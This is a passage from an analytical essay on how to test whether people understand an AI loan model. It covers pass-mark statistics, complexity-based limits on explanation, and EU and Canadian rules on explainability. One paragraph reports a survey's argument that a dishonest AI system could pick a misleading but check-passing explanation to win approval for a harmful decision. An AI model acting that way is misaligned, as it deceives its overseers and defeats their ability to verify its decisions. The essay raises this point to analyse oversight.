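or about 50% to 70%. If the bank requires 60% of all its officers to be able to pass, this result hardly shows whether they meet the requirement. About 70 of the 100 would have to pass before the whole interval lay above 60%. With three passes out of five, the interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%.

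A perfect result from a small panel is also weak evidence. Peh and colleagues use a formula for how often something could still happen when it has not happened in any trial so far. Applied to the bank, it gives the number of inspectors who must all know an item before the bank can be 95% confident that the share who don't know it is below t:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − t).

If 29 inspectors are tested and all of them know where the model fails, the result shows that fewer than 10% of inspectors overall don't know. Showing that the share is below 5% takes 59 inspectors who all know. If only five are tested and all of them know, the result shows only that the share is below about 45%.

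The choice of questions also adds error. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, a set of about 50 questions had a reliability of 0.73 in the worse year, and reaching 0.90 would have taken 166 similar questions. By the same calculation, five such questions would have a reliability of 0.21. The bank should therefore ask several questions about each of its five items before recording that somebody knows it.

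Examiners can adjust the pass mark to allow for this error. Kassab and colleagues lowered it by one standard error, about 4.5 percentage points, which gives students the benefit of the doubt. It is less clear that a model should get the same benefit, because applicants may suffer if the bank wrongly passes it.

### What a wrong verdict costs

The bank can pass a model that its officers don't understand well enough or fail one that they do. Raising the mark makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to choose between two decisions when the mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that enough officers understand the model, A the cost of wrongly passing it and B the cost of wrongly failing it. Passing has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and failing has an expected cost of pB, so the bank should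 pass the model if

p ≥ A/(A + B).

If a wrong pass is nine times as bad as a wrong fail, the bank should pass the model only when it is at least 90% sure that enough officers understand it. The bank may therefore be right to fail a model that enough officers probably understand. In Elkan's example, a bank reasonably refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

Suppose again that the bank wants at least 60% of all its officers to be able to pass and tests 100 of them. If it starts out considering every possible share equally likely, the costs move the required result as follows:

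| Cost of a wrong pass compared with a wrong fail | Required certainty | Passes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 54 |
| Equal | 50% | 61 |
| 9 times | 90% | 67 |
| 99 times | 99% | 72 |

Even a very large difference in costs moves the pass mark by less than 20 points here. With fewer inspectors, the bank would be less certain and the costs would matter more. The table also depends on the assumption that 60% of officers is enough. The costs determine how sure the bank must be that it has met this requirement, but the requirement itself needs a separate justification.

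The calculation treats all wrong passes as equally bad, whether officers fall just short of the required level or know almost nothing. In *Decisions Based on Tests*, Mellenbergh and van der Linden (1978) instead let the loss from passing a student rise steadily the further the student's true level is below the required one, and the loss from failing a student rise steadily the further that level is above it. Each decision can also have a fixed loss. If the two fixed losses are equal, the best pass mark does not depend on how steeply the other losses rise, because the benefit of passing someone well above the required level offsets the harm of passing someone well below it. Offsetting them may be reasonable for a course that students can repeat. It is much less reasonable if one officer's ignorance could ruin an applicant, since another officer's excellent knowledge would not repair the damage.

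Their method also corrects for luck. Suppose officers need a true level of 0.7, their average is 0.6 and the test has a reliability of 0.5. The best mark with equal fixed costs is then

0.6 + (0.7 − 0.6)/0.5 = 0.8.

An officer who scores 0.7 on such an unreliable test probably had some luck, and their true level is more likely to be around 0.65.

The pass mark also depends on whose harms are counted. Failing a model that should pass mostly hurts the developer and the bank, while passing one that should fail may hurt applicants. If the developer estimates these harms, the pass mark will probably be too low.

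### Training to the test

Once a pass mark matters, developers have a reason to raise the score. Some ways of doing this are welcome, such as building a simpler model. But a developer who knows the questions could also write explanations that contain little besides the answers.

Peh and colleagues face a similar problem, because a candidate may paste the task into an AI assistant and submit the output. Before using a question, they let the AI attempt it alone, and they revise it if the AI does about as well as a careful person. They argue that examiners should try the strongest shortcut they can think of, since a question that can't be answered with a crude shortcut may still be answerable with a better one. The bank could similarly give its test to people who have never seen the model and have only read a one-page crib sheet. If they pass, the test is not measuring comprehension of the model.

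Developers can also keep testing until they get the result they want. If a model has a 10% chance of passing with any one panel, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once with five panels. The medical students in Heidelberg could retake each of their three exams twice. Möltner and colleagues estimated that about half of those below the minimum standard would eventually pass, assuming they learned nothing between attempts. A regulator could prevent developers from doing this by requiring them to register each panel in advance and report every result.

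The usual defence against coaching is to keep the questions secret and replace them often. Peh and colleagues publish their scoring method but not their questions or answer keys. Withholding them makes it harder for developers to coach inspectors for the test, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the questions were too easy or the judges' estimates made sense.

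## Limits on what inspectors can comprehend

Even if the bank chooses its threshold carefully, no inspector may be able to reach it. Suppose an inspector has the time and memory to learn at most B information items. On a list of n equally weighted items, her score can't exceed B/n. If she learns one item a minute, eight hours a day, for 250 days a year, B is 120,000 after a year. She could learn all the terms of a 10,000-term regression in about a month. But if the list has ten million items, one for each part of a large network, her score after a year can't exceed 0.012.

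When a task sets the threshold, the length of the full list doesn't matter. If advising refused applicants requires r particular items, the inspector can reach the threshold whenever r is no more than B.

This calculation assumes she has to learn each item separately. People don't learn the even numbers one at a time, because a short rule covers them all. How much of a complex model she can comprehend therefore depends partly on whether the model has a short description.

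### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short line of code can print "01" a million times, so that two-million-digit string has low complexity. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for long strings.

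In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies this measure to models. The complexity of a model f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f, and Rao counts it as interpretable if K(g) is below some limit.

A model can be far less complex than its size suggests. A network with a billion parameters might do nothing but add two numbers, which a one-line program can also do. There is also no general method for calculating a model's complexity, K(f). *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a related theorem by Gregory Chaitin, that no formal system can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. A bank that fails to find a short explanation of a large model may therefore never be able to prove that there isn't one.

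### What a simpler explanation gets wrong

Rao's main theorem concerns explanations that are much simpler than the model. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that g gives the same output as f for every input.
2. The shortest program for g, which has length K(g), then also computes f.
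3. No program that computes f is shorter than K(f), so K(f) ≤ K(g).
4. This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller than K(f) − c.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and it guarantees only that a simpler explanation differs from the model in at least one case. Suppose a bank's model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, giving 2²⁰ (1,048,576) kinds of applicant. The model approves anyone with at least 12 favourable facts, except for one kind of applicant with 13. Describing the exception takes about 20 more bits. An explanation that leaves it out is simpler than the model and wrong about one kind of applicant in a million. A loan officer who learned only the rule would pass almost any test on randomly chosen cases. She could score 0.9999, since the theorem rules out only a perfect score.

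Rao also gives a lower bound on the worst error of a simpler explanation, which is the smallest amount by which another possible output can differ from the model's. If the model gives a risk to the nearest percentage point, the explanation must be wrong by at least one point for at least one input. If the output can be any real number, the bound is zero, which is uninformative because no error can be smaller than that.

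From these results Rao derives a trilemma: no regulatory system can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The argument assumes that the error grows the further a model's complexity exceeds what people can handle. But the bound on the error does not depend on the size of this excess, so the proof shows only that the error is not zero.

Larger errors are unavoidable for a model with no pattern. Suppose the bank decided each of the 1,048,576 cases by flipping a coin and stored the results in a table. Rao's proof shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the table, or 189,000 bits, would almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the cases. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table. This is too strong, because an explanation that copies three quarters of the table and gives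 the rest their more common answer is wrong about at most an eighth of the cases.

That is close to the limit of human memory. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* cites the world record for memorising pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. An inspector who could memorise that much would know 22% of the bank's table. If she guessed the rest, she would get about 61% of the whole table right. Training or better presentation would not help much, because the table contains nothing to understand.

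Useful models are not like this table, since they have to find patterns that also hold for new cases. Rao therefore also considers smooth models, whose output cannot change faster than a certain rate L as the inputs change. If each of d inputs runs from 0 to 1, someone can divide the range of each input into m equal parts, which divides all possible inputs into mᵈ boxes. Giving the model's output at the centre of each box describes the model with an error of at most

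L√d / (2m).

With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the description needs this many boxes:

| Inputs | Parts per input | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |

The table shows how long this kind of description gets, but a model may have a much shorter one. A model that averages its ten inputs is smooth enough to qualify, and one sentence describes it exactly. Rao states a lower bound on the error for every smooth model, but this can't be right, because a model that always gives the same output is smooth and has a very short exact description. Some smooth models need enormous descriptions, but we can't tell which ones from their smoothness and number of inputs alone.

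Real data can also make the problem easier. If ten inputs all depend on two underlying quantities, actual applicants fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Rao shows that the number of boxes then grows with the required accuracy as if there were only two inputs.

### Explaining a small region

An explanation of a few similar cases can be far simpler than one of the whole model. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases, then the output for any case within distance r of a given case differs from the given case's output by at most Lr. When Lr is no more than the permitted error, a single number, the output for the given case, describes the whole region.

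For example, suppose a model's predicted risk changes by at most two percentage points for each $1,000 of debt, and the model predicts a 30% risk for one applicant. For anyone who differs from her only by having up to $2,000 more or less debt, it predicts between 26% and 34%. "About 30%" is therefore accurate to within four points for all of them, however complicated the model is elsewhere.

Rao claims that explanations stay about this simple for larger regions. The proof uses a program that finds which small part of the region a case is in and returns the corresponding number. But unless the numbers follow a pattern, the program has to store them all, so the result holds only for small regions.

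The single number is also a poor explanation, because the applicant can't tell from it whether reducing her debt would help, let alone how much she would need to reduce it. A regression line for the same region would be slightly longer and much more useful.

### The four-way trade-off

Rao treats a model as a fixed function and ignores how well it performs. The theorem in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, published in May 2026, links explanation to performance and also covers models that choose their outputs partly at random, such as language models. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold, and the paper makes each of them precise:

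- **Complexity of the environment** is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output when given the input.
- **Performance** depends on the probability Q that the model gives to the right output. The paper measures the model's surprise, −log₂ Q, which is low when the model performs well.
- **Complete faithfulness** means that a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output from the explanation, to any precision.
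- **Interpretability** requires a short explanation. Shortness is not sufficient, but people cannot read or remember an explanation that is too long.

For an input x and a right output y, let E be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with x. Let C be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Then

−log₂ Q + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds on average over all inputs and outputs.

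The proof turns the explanation into part of a program for y. From the explanation, a computer can calculate the probability of every possible output. A standard code then picks out y using about −log₂ Q bits, so likely outputs get short codes. The logarithm of E covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. Together these pieces produce y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so.

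Suppose C averages 10,000 bits and the model's surprisal 2,000. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has to average nearly 8,000 bits. At seven bits per character, this is about 1,140 characters, or 200 words, which an inspector could easily read.

The theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the output. A program can contain y and print it, so C is never much greater than the length of y. For a loan decision, y is one bit and the theorem sets no useful limit. For an answer of a few paragraphs, it may require a few paragraphs of explanation. Only very long outputs, such as detailed images, could require an explanation of a single case that is too long for people to read. An explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the longest one required for a single case. For a large language model, it probably has to be much longer, but the theorem doesn't prove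 this.

The paper illustrates human limits with a language model's parameters, which are a completely faithful explanation of the model. A person reading 238 words a minute without stopping would take in about four billion bits a year, so reading a model with seven billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take 14 years. But a much shorter complete explanation may exist.

Complexity that comes from chance doesn't lengthen the explanation either. If the right output is a series of 1,000 coin flips, C is about 1,000 bits, but even the best model's surprise is also about 1,000 bits, and "each flip is fair" explains that model completely. The theorem requires a long explanation only when a model confidently gives right answers that no short program could produce from the question, such as when it recites a telephone directory.

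Nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment, so the paper treats high complexity as a hypothesis. The supporting evidence is that no program wrote good text before large language models. The theorem also does not account for how long it takes to work anything out from an explanation.

When the four conditions conflict, the paper recommends that practitioners give up complete faithfulness in most cases and explain the parts of the model's behaviour that matter for the purpose. Someone who needs complete faithfulness could instead use a simpler model and accept worse performance. The bank could also simplify the environment, for instance by using the model only for one standard loan and having people handle unusual applications.

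Giving up complete faithfulness loses little if the threshold is well below 1. An inspector who needs only 80% of the items doesn't need an explanation that lets her calculate every probability. If the threshold comes from a task, the explanation has to be accurate about whatever the task requires. An auditor looking for a single forbidden behaviour may need the explanation to be exact about that behaviour, but can accept large errors elsewhere.

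### Claims that advanced AI is incomprehensible

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes much stronger claims. Unexplainability means that, for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation. Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted domains, and accepts that people can understand simple systems such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

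One argument uses the example of a model that relies on a hundred facts about a loan applicant. Listing all hundred, with the network's weights, would be of little use as an explanation. Giving only the two most important would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision. This is a real difficulty, but many explanations fall between these extremes. The bank could report the two main facts and add, after checking, that no realistic change to the other 98 would have reversed the decision. That explanation would be completely accurate about what it covers.

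Yampolskiy also compares explanation to lossless compression. There are more strings of a given length than shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten every string. If each decision corresponds to a string, some decisions have no shorter description. But this shows only that such decisions are possible. A system could make only decisions that have short explanations, though Yampolskiy objects that it would then sometimes be unable to make the best decision.

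The argument for incomprehensibility relies partly on differences in ability. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Yampolskiy suggests that people could not understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But people can understand more than they can hold in short-term memory by using paper and computers and by working together. And IQ scores rank people against one another, so they don't measure how hard a concept is.

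In another argument, Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has true statements that cannot be proved within it, and Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation. This confuses proving that a model made a decision with proving that the decision was right. If a model refuses an applicant, a complete record of the calculation proves that it did so, and such a record always exists when the calculation finishes. There may be no proof that the refusal was right, but the same is true of human decisions.

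Brcic and Yampolskiy later surveyed impossibility results in AI and listed both claims as not proved. They write that the original arguments equate explanation with proof, define understanding vaguely and do not specify how to measure accuracy. They list as proved a related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth, which shows that certain systems cannot fully comprehend themselves. But comprehension in that theorem means the ability to produce correct proofs about a program, which is very different from what a loan officer needs. They also note that the limits of human comprehension seem to be poorly researched and measured.

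The survey also argues, with a sketch of a proof, that a dishonest system could win approval for a harmful decision by choosing an explanation that makes the decision look harmless. Several simple explanations usually fit the same decision, and an inspector who can't follow the full calculation can't tell which is right. Inspectors can rule out some false explanations by checking them against new cases, but a system that predicted the checks might choose an explanation that passes them.

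Yampolskiy's claims concern only "certain decisions". If they are true, they would prevent a perfect score on a list that included every decision, but a threshold of 0.9 could still be reached if the incomprehensible decisions were rare. A threshold set by a task could not be reached if the task depended on understanding one of these decisions, such as approving a superintelligent system's plan on the basis of a complete explanation.

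### Why a short description can be hard to understand

Rao takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand a function. This is doubtful because, as José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado observed in 1998 (quoted by Yampolskiy), Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information but not how hard it is to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

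A short program can be hard for a person to follow. For example, a short program can produce any number of digits of pi, so the first 70,000 digits have low complexity. But nobody could work out the 70,000th digit in their head from the program, and memorising all 70,000 set a world record. In Muggleton's experiment, the program for "ancestor" was also short but was the hardest to understand.

A long description can also be easy to understand. A telephone directory has high complexity, but people understand what it contains and can find any number within a minute. If a model answers questions by looking them up in such a list, an inspector can understand how it works without memorising the list. She would score close to 0 if every entry counted as an information item, but she could do any task in which she was allowed to consult the directory.

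What people already know also affects what they can comprehend. A doctor may immediately understand "the model follows the usual guidelines, except for pregnant patients", while someone else would need to read the guidelines first. Kolmogorov complexity can allow for this by giving the program background information that doesn't count toward its length. But a person's knowledge is hard to write down, and the shortest program might use it in ways that the person could not follow.

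The complexity results therefore don't establish a limit on human comprehension. Measuring how many rules people can learn and apply, as Ai and colleagues attempted with their cognitive window, would give a better estimate.

### Explanatory optimism and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by neural networks that generalise, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. A network generalises when it uses regularities in its training data to deal with cases it has not seen. They identify such regularities with compressibility. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions. If a network has learned something like the equation, there is a short description for people to find.

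They also require more than matching outputs. They define explanatory faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. If two programs sort a list into the same order by different methods, an account of one is not faithful to the other. An inspector could likewise predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how it works. This mistake is not covered by Rao's theorems, which concern only inputs and outputs.

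The strongest reason for optimism is that networks learn from a world that people already partly understand. But something compressible may not be understandable, as the example of the zip file shows. Networks also often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. Some of these may just be unfamiliar, and Ayonrinde has proposed ways of teaching them. Others might be alien concepts, which no person could learn even with the best teaching. The conjecture is false if the algorithms of networks that generalise depend on alien concepts.

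It would be hard to show that a concept is alien, because even if a hundred experts failed to learn it, a better teacher might succeed with the next one. Explaining some concepts doesn't show that none are alien either, since researchers naturally explain the easiest parts of a network first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true, which is a good reason to hope that it is true but not evidence for it.

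Alien concepts would limit a score defined as a share of all items. If they made up a tenth of the total weight, no person or team could score above 0.9. If people can learn every concept, this limit disappears, but they may not have time to learn enough of them. Networks also memorise some answers and use unreliable rules of thumb, and the conjecture doesn't imply that people could understand these. For a particular task, alien concepts matter only if the task requires them. A loan officer could advise an applicant well without understanding how the model represents something that doesn't affect the applicant's case.

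### Whether complexity can defeat an explanation

In *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that complexity cannot make something unexplainable. They consider four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and argue that each applies to neural networks. On one account, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. Adding more laws and conditions makes the derivation harder to follow, but it still explains the event. The same reasoning suggests that a complete account of how a network refused an applicant could explain the refusal even if it had a billion steps.

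This separates explaining from making someone understand. That is a reasonable use of the word "explanation", since a proof is still a proof when a reader can't follow it. But it doesn't help the bank reach either kind of threshold, because a model could be explainable in this sense even if every inspector scored 0 on the full list and none could do the task.

Páez replied in *Axe the X in XAI* (2024) that the four accounts do not apply to deep neural networks as they do to natural phenomena, and that what XAI calls explanation has little in common with scientific explanation. He prefers the term "understandable AI" and would judge understanding by whether people can do things such as use a system successfully and draw correct inferences from it. This favours basing the threshold on a task. An inspector could meet such a threshold knowing only a tiny share of a network's parts, and memorising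 thousands of parts might not be enough to meet it.

Some tasks, however, require knowledge of nearly the whole model. To be confident that a model has no harmful behaviour, an auditor has to examine every part or find a general argument that covers them all. If the model is too large to examine and nobody has such an argument, inspectors can't meet a threshold set by this task any more than they can achieve a high score on the full list.

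## What laws and engineering requirements ask for

Some laws require companies and governments to make AI systems understandable to particular people. These laws usually name the inspectors and often list some information items, but describe the threshold with adjectives such as "sufficient" or "meaningful".

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider of a system develops it or puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it at work. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both a provider and a deployer.

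Article 13, in the European Commission's online text, requires the operation of a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that deployers can comprehend. These must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

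The instructions must therefore say where the model fails, which is the last of the bank's five items and was known to only one of the five inspectors. Article 13 is less definite about the other four items. It requires the provider to describe the input data "when appropriate" and to give information that helps explain or interpret the output "where applicable". A provider could argue that the second requirement does not apply to a system that cannot explain its outputs.

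Article 14, also in the European Commission's text, covers the people a deployer assigns to oversee the system. The provider must enable them "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much, which is knowledge about themselves more than about the model.

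The Commission's 2021 proposal, quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Taken literally, that would have set a threshold of 1. In the final wording, "properly" lowers the threshold and "relevant" shortens the list of items, but neither word specifies by how much. The only number in Article 14 is a minimum of two competent people, who must separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

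In the European Commission's text, Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a deployer uses the system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

| Article | Who must understand | What they must understand | How well |
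|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Deployers | The output and the instructions for use | "Sufficiently transparent", "comprehensible" |
| 14 | People who oversee the system | Capacities, limitations and output | "Properly", "correctly" |
| 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides it for significant decisions that are fully automated. A borrower refused automatically would therefore rely on the GDPR, while one refused by a loan officer who used the model's output might need Article 86. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR right may limit Article 86's practical effect.

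In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice began to define what the GDPR right requires. According to *How to Explain Automated Decisions*, an analysis by the law firm Clark Hill, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Handing over the model's parameters would therefore not suffice, and the words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that names the wrong inputs. A wide range of other explanations could still qualify. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still asks how far the judgment and the GDPR together create an enforceable right to an explanation.

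### What "sufficiently transparent" leaves to be decided

Article 13 ties transparency to the tasks of interpreting the output and using it appropriately. As with Kelp's task-based threshold, someone still has to decide what those tasks involve.

"Interpreting" an output could mean knowing that a score of 0.794 indicates a fairly high risk, or knowing why this applicant got that score. "Appropriate" use could mean following the instructions, or noticing when the model is wrong and overruling it. A deployer is usually an organisation, so somebody also has to decide which employees must be able to do these things, and how many can fail before the system is no longer transparent enough. Everyone at the bank might pass on the least demanding reading of each term. But the bank fails if every loan officer has to know when to overrule the model, because none of the three knows where it goes wrong.

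Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, objected to this vagueness and hoped that standards such as ISO/IEC TS 6254 would supply the details, but the definition in that specification does not specify how much understanding is required. The paper also shows why one standard may not be enough. A refused borrower needs an explanation of one decision, and so does a company director who wants to check whether a recommendation is plausible before acting on it. A developer responsible for a product's safety may need an explanation of the whole model.

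A harmonised standard, a European technical standard that companies can follow to show they comply with the law, could provide a test. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. AESIA published its own recommendations for use until the standards are ready.

Guidance on the GDPR right is similar. The Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidelines until May 2026. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, advises companies to make explanations "concrete, personalised and understandable". This advice helps a company write a better letter to a borrower, but it does not specify how many borrowers have to understand the letter.

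In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC comes closer to a test, arguing that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To test this, an examiner could give refused applicants their explanations, some of which reveal a mistake such as a wrong income, and count how many applicants find the mistake.

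### When the duties start

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as loan models, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under EU safety law. The legislators gave the late arrival of standards and guidance as one reason for the delay.

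A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore keep using an old loan model for years without meeting the requirements of either article.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list it among the postponed provisions. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a borrower can use the right before then.

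The Omnibus also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy, meaning general knowledge about AI. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones. The change shows that legislators were reluctant to make employers answer for what their staff understand, although AI literacy differs from comprehension of a particular model.

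### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal institutions have duties that depend on how much harm an automated decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires them to assess each automated system before using it and assign it an impact level from I to IV. The level comes from a scored questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

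In the directive's 2023 version, an institution with a system at Level I only had to publish a general explanation of common results. At the top of the scale, it had to give an explanation in plain language to every client whom it denied a benefit or service. The duty to train staff also grew with the level:

| Level | Likely impact | Training for staff |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None |
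| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Documentation on the system |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Documentation and completed courses |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |

At Level IV, the institution has to verify only that employees completed the training, so an employee could attend every course and still not know when the system fails. A test at the end of the training would be a small addition.

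The government found a similar gap in the duty to explain. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck*, part of a review of the directive, notes that criteria for a meaningful explanation "are absent". The Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* had recommended establishing some. The 2023 version specifies what explanations must describe, which partly defines the required information items, but it doesn't specify how well a client must understand them. The government later amended the directive again, and Etemad (2026) reports in *SCITUS* that older systems had to comply with the new version by 24 June 2026.

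Scaling duties to impact is sensible, since understanding takes time and a mistake about a parking permit matters less than one about a deportation. But the directive scales the effort put into explaining, which doesn't always improve comprehension. The government already scores 106 questions to decide how serious a system is, and it could also set a comprehension test for the most serious systems.

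### A template for requirements

Requirements engineering is the work of establishing and writing down what a software system must do. In 2019, Köhl and colleagues proposed a template for explainability requirements, which Leue and colleagues compare with later templates. Under the 2019 template, a system is explainable for a group G, in a context C, with respect to an aspect Y of the thing to be explained, if something can produce an explanation in C that makes any representative member of G understand Y.

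For the loan model, G might be loan officers, the thing to be explained might be a refusal, and Y might be the change that would reverse it. In the scoring scheme, G corresponds to the inspectors, Y to the items, and C to the time and tools. The word "understand" is still undefined, so two people could fill in every slot identically and still disagree about whether the system meets the requirement.

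Leue and colleagues try to define understanding with Speith's abilities, but they require a person to have only "one or several" of them. A loan officer who could only recognise that an output means refusal would meet this definition. Leue and colleagues also don't say how to measure the contribution an explanation has to make. They check their requirements against two imagined traffic scenarios, in one of which an ambulance driver asks how to cross a busy junction. A developer could test whether the explanation helps by comparing how many drivers choose a safe route with and without it.

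### Making requirements testable

Engineers who try to write such requirements soon find that the threshold is missing. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck to think aloud while writing explainability requirements for a real safety feature, Active Side Guard Assist. The participants worked in three groups to collect requirements through interviews, brainstorming or analysing users' tasks. They and the researchers merged the results into one document. New groups then specified the requirements in structured sentences or in two kinds of diagram, and checked them through user feedback, walkthroughs or comparing them with the law.

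The participants did not agree on what an explanation was. During brainstorming, they drifted towards properties they knew how to measure, such as performance and safety. When specifying the requirements, they were unsure how to make them measurable. When checking the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone understand or decide. Those who compared the requirements with the law struggled with its abstract terms.

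These preliminary results come from eight people at one company, none of them legal experts, so some of the trouble with the law was to be expected. But the account of how the problem spreads is convincing. A group that hasn't decided what people should understand can't write a requirement precise enough for anyone to check.

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, June 2026) presents a guideline for writing requirements. The researchers collected desirable properties of requirements from eight sources and three interviews with developers, and had 20 practitioners rate 21 of them. The final guideline has ten properties, including clarity, completeness and verifiability. To make a requirement verifiable, the writer should give measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages, and avoid words such as "user-friendly".

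They also built a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests changes. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Because everyone used the tool second, some of the gain may have come from practice. Eighteen developers then rated the two sets about equally, with no significant difference in writing quality or expected help with implementation.

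The participants also had the guideline when they wrote by hand, so the experiment tests the tool, not the guideline. No one built the explanations or tried them on users. One of the lowest-rated requirements written with the tool called for explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand". It did not specify which part of the app was hard, when the explanations should appear or how to check that they worked, even though the tool scores every draft for verifiability.

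The guideline leaves out correctness and suitability for the audience because nobody can judge them from the text of a requirement alone, but both matter a great deal for explainability. A writer could therefore satisfy all ten properties with "The system shall display an explanation of at most 50 words within two seconds." This requirement is easy to verify, but it does not require anyone to understand the model.

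### A sample requirement for the loan model

A testable requirement for comprehension has to fill in the template's slots and add a pass mark. The bank could write one like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inspectors | 60 randomly chosen loan officers who decide applications alone and have had the usual training |
| Context | At their own desks, with the model's explanations of 20 past decisions and up to five minutes per question |
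| Item 1 | Predict the model's decision on a new application |
| Item 2 | Name a change that would reverse a given refusal |
| Item 3 | Recognise an application of a kind on which the model is unreliable |
| Pass mark for an officer | At least 8 of 10 questions right on each item |
| Pass mark for the model | At least 54 of the 60 officers pass |

The three items match the third, fourth and fifth on the bank's original list. The bank can mark the first two by running the model. For the third, it could call the model unreliable on any kind of application where borrowers have defaulted at least twice as often as the model predicted. This definition misses good applicants whom the model wrongly refuses, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

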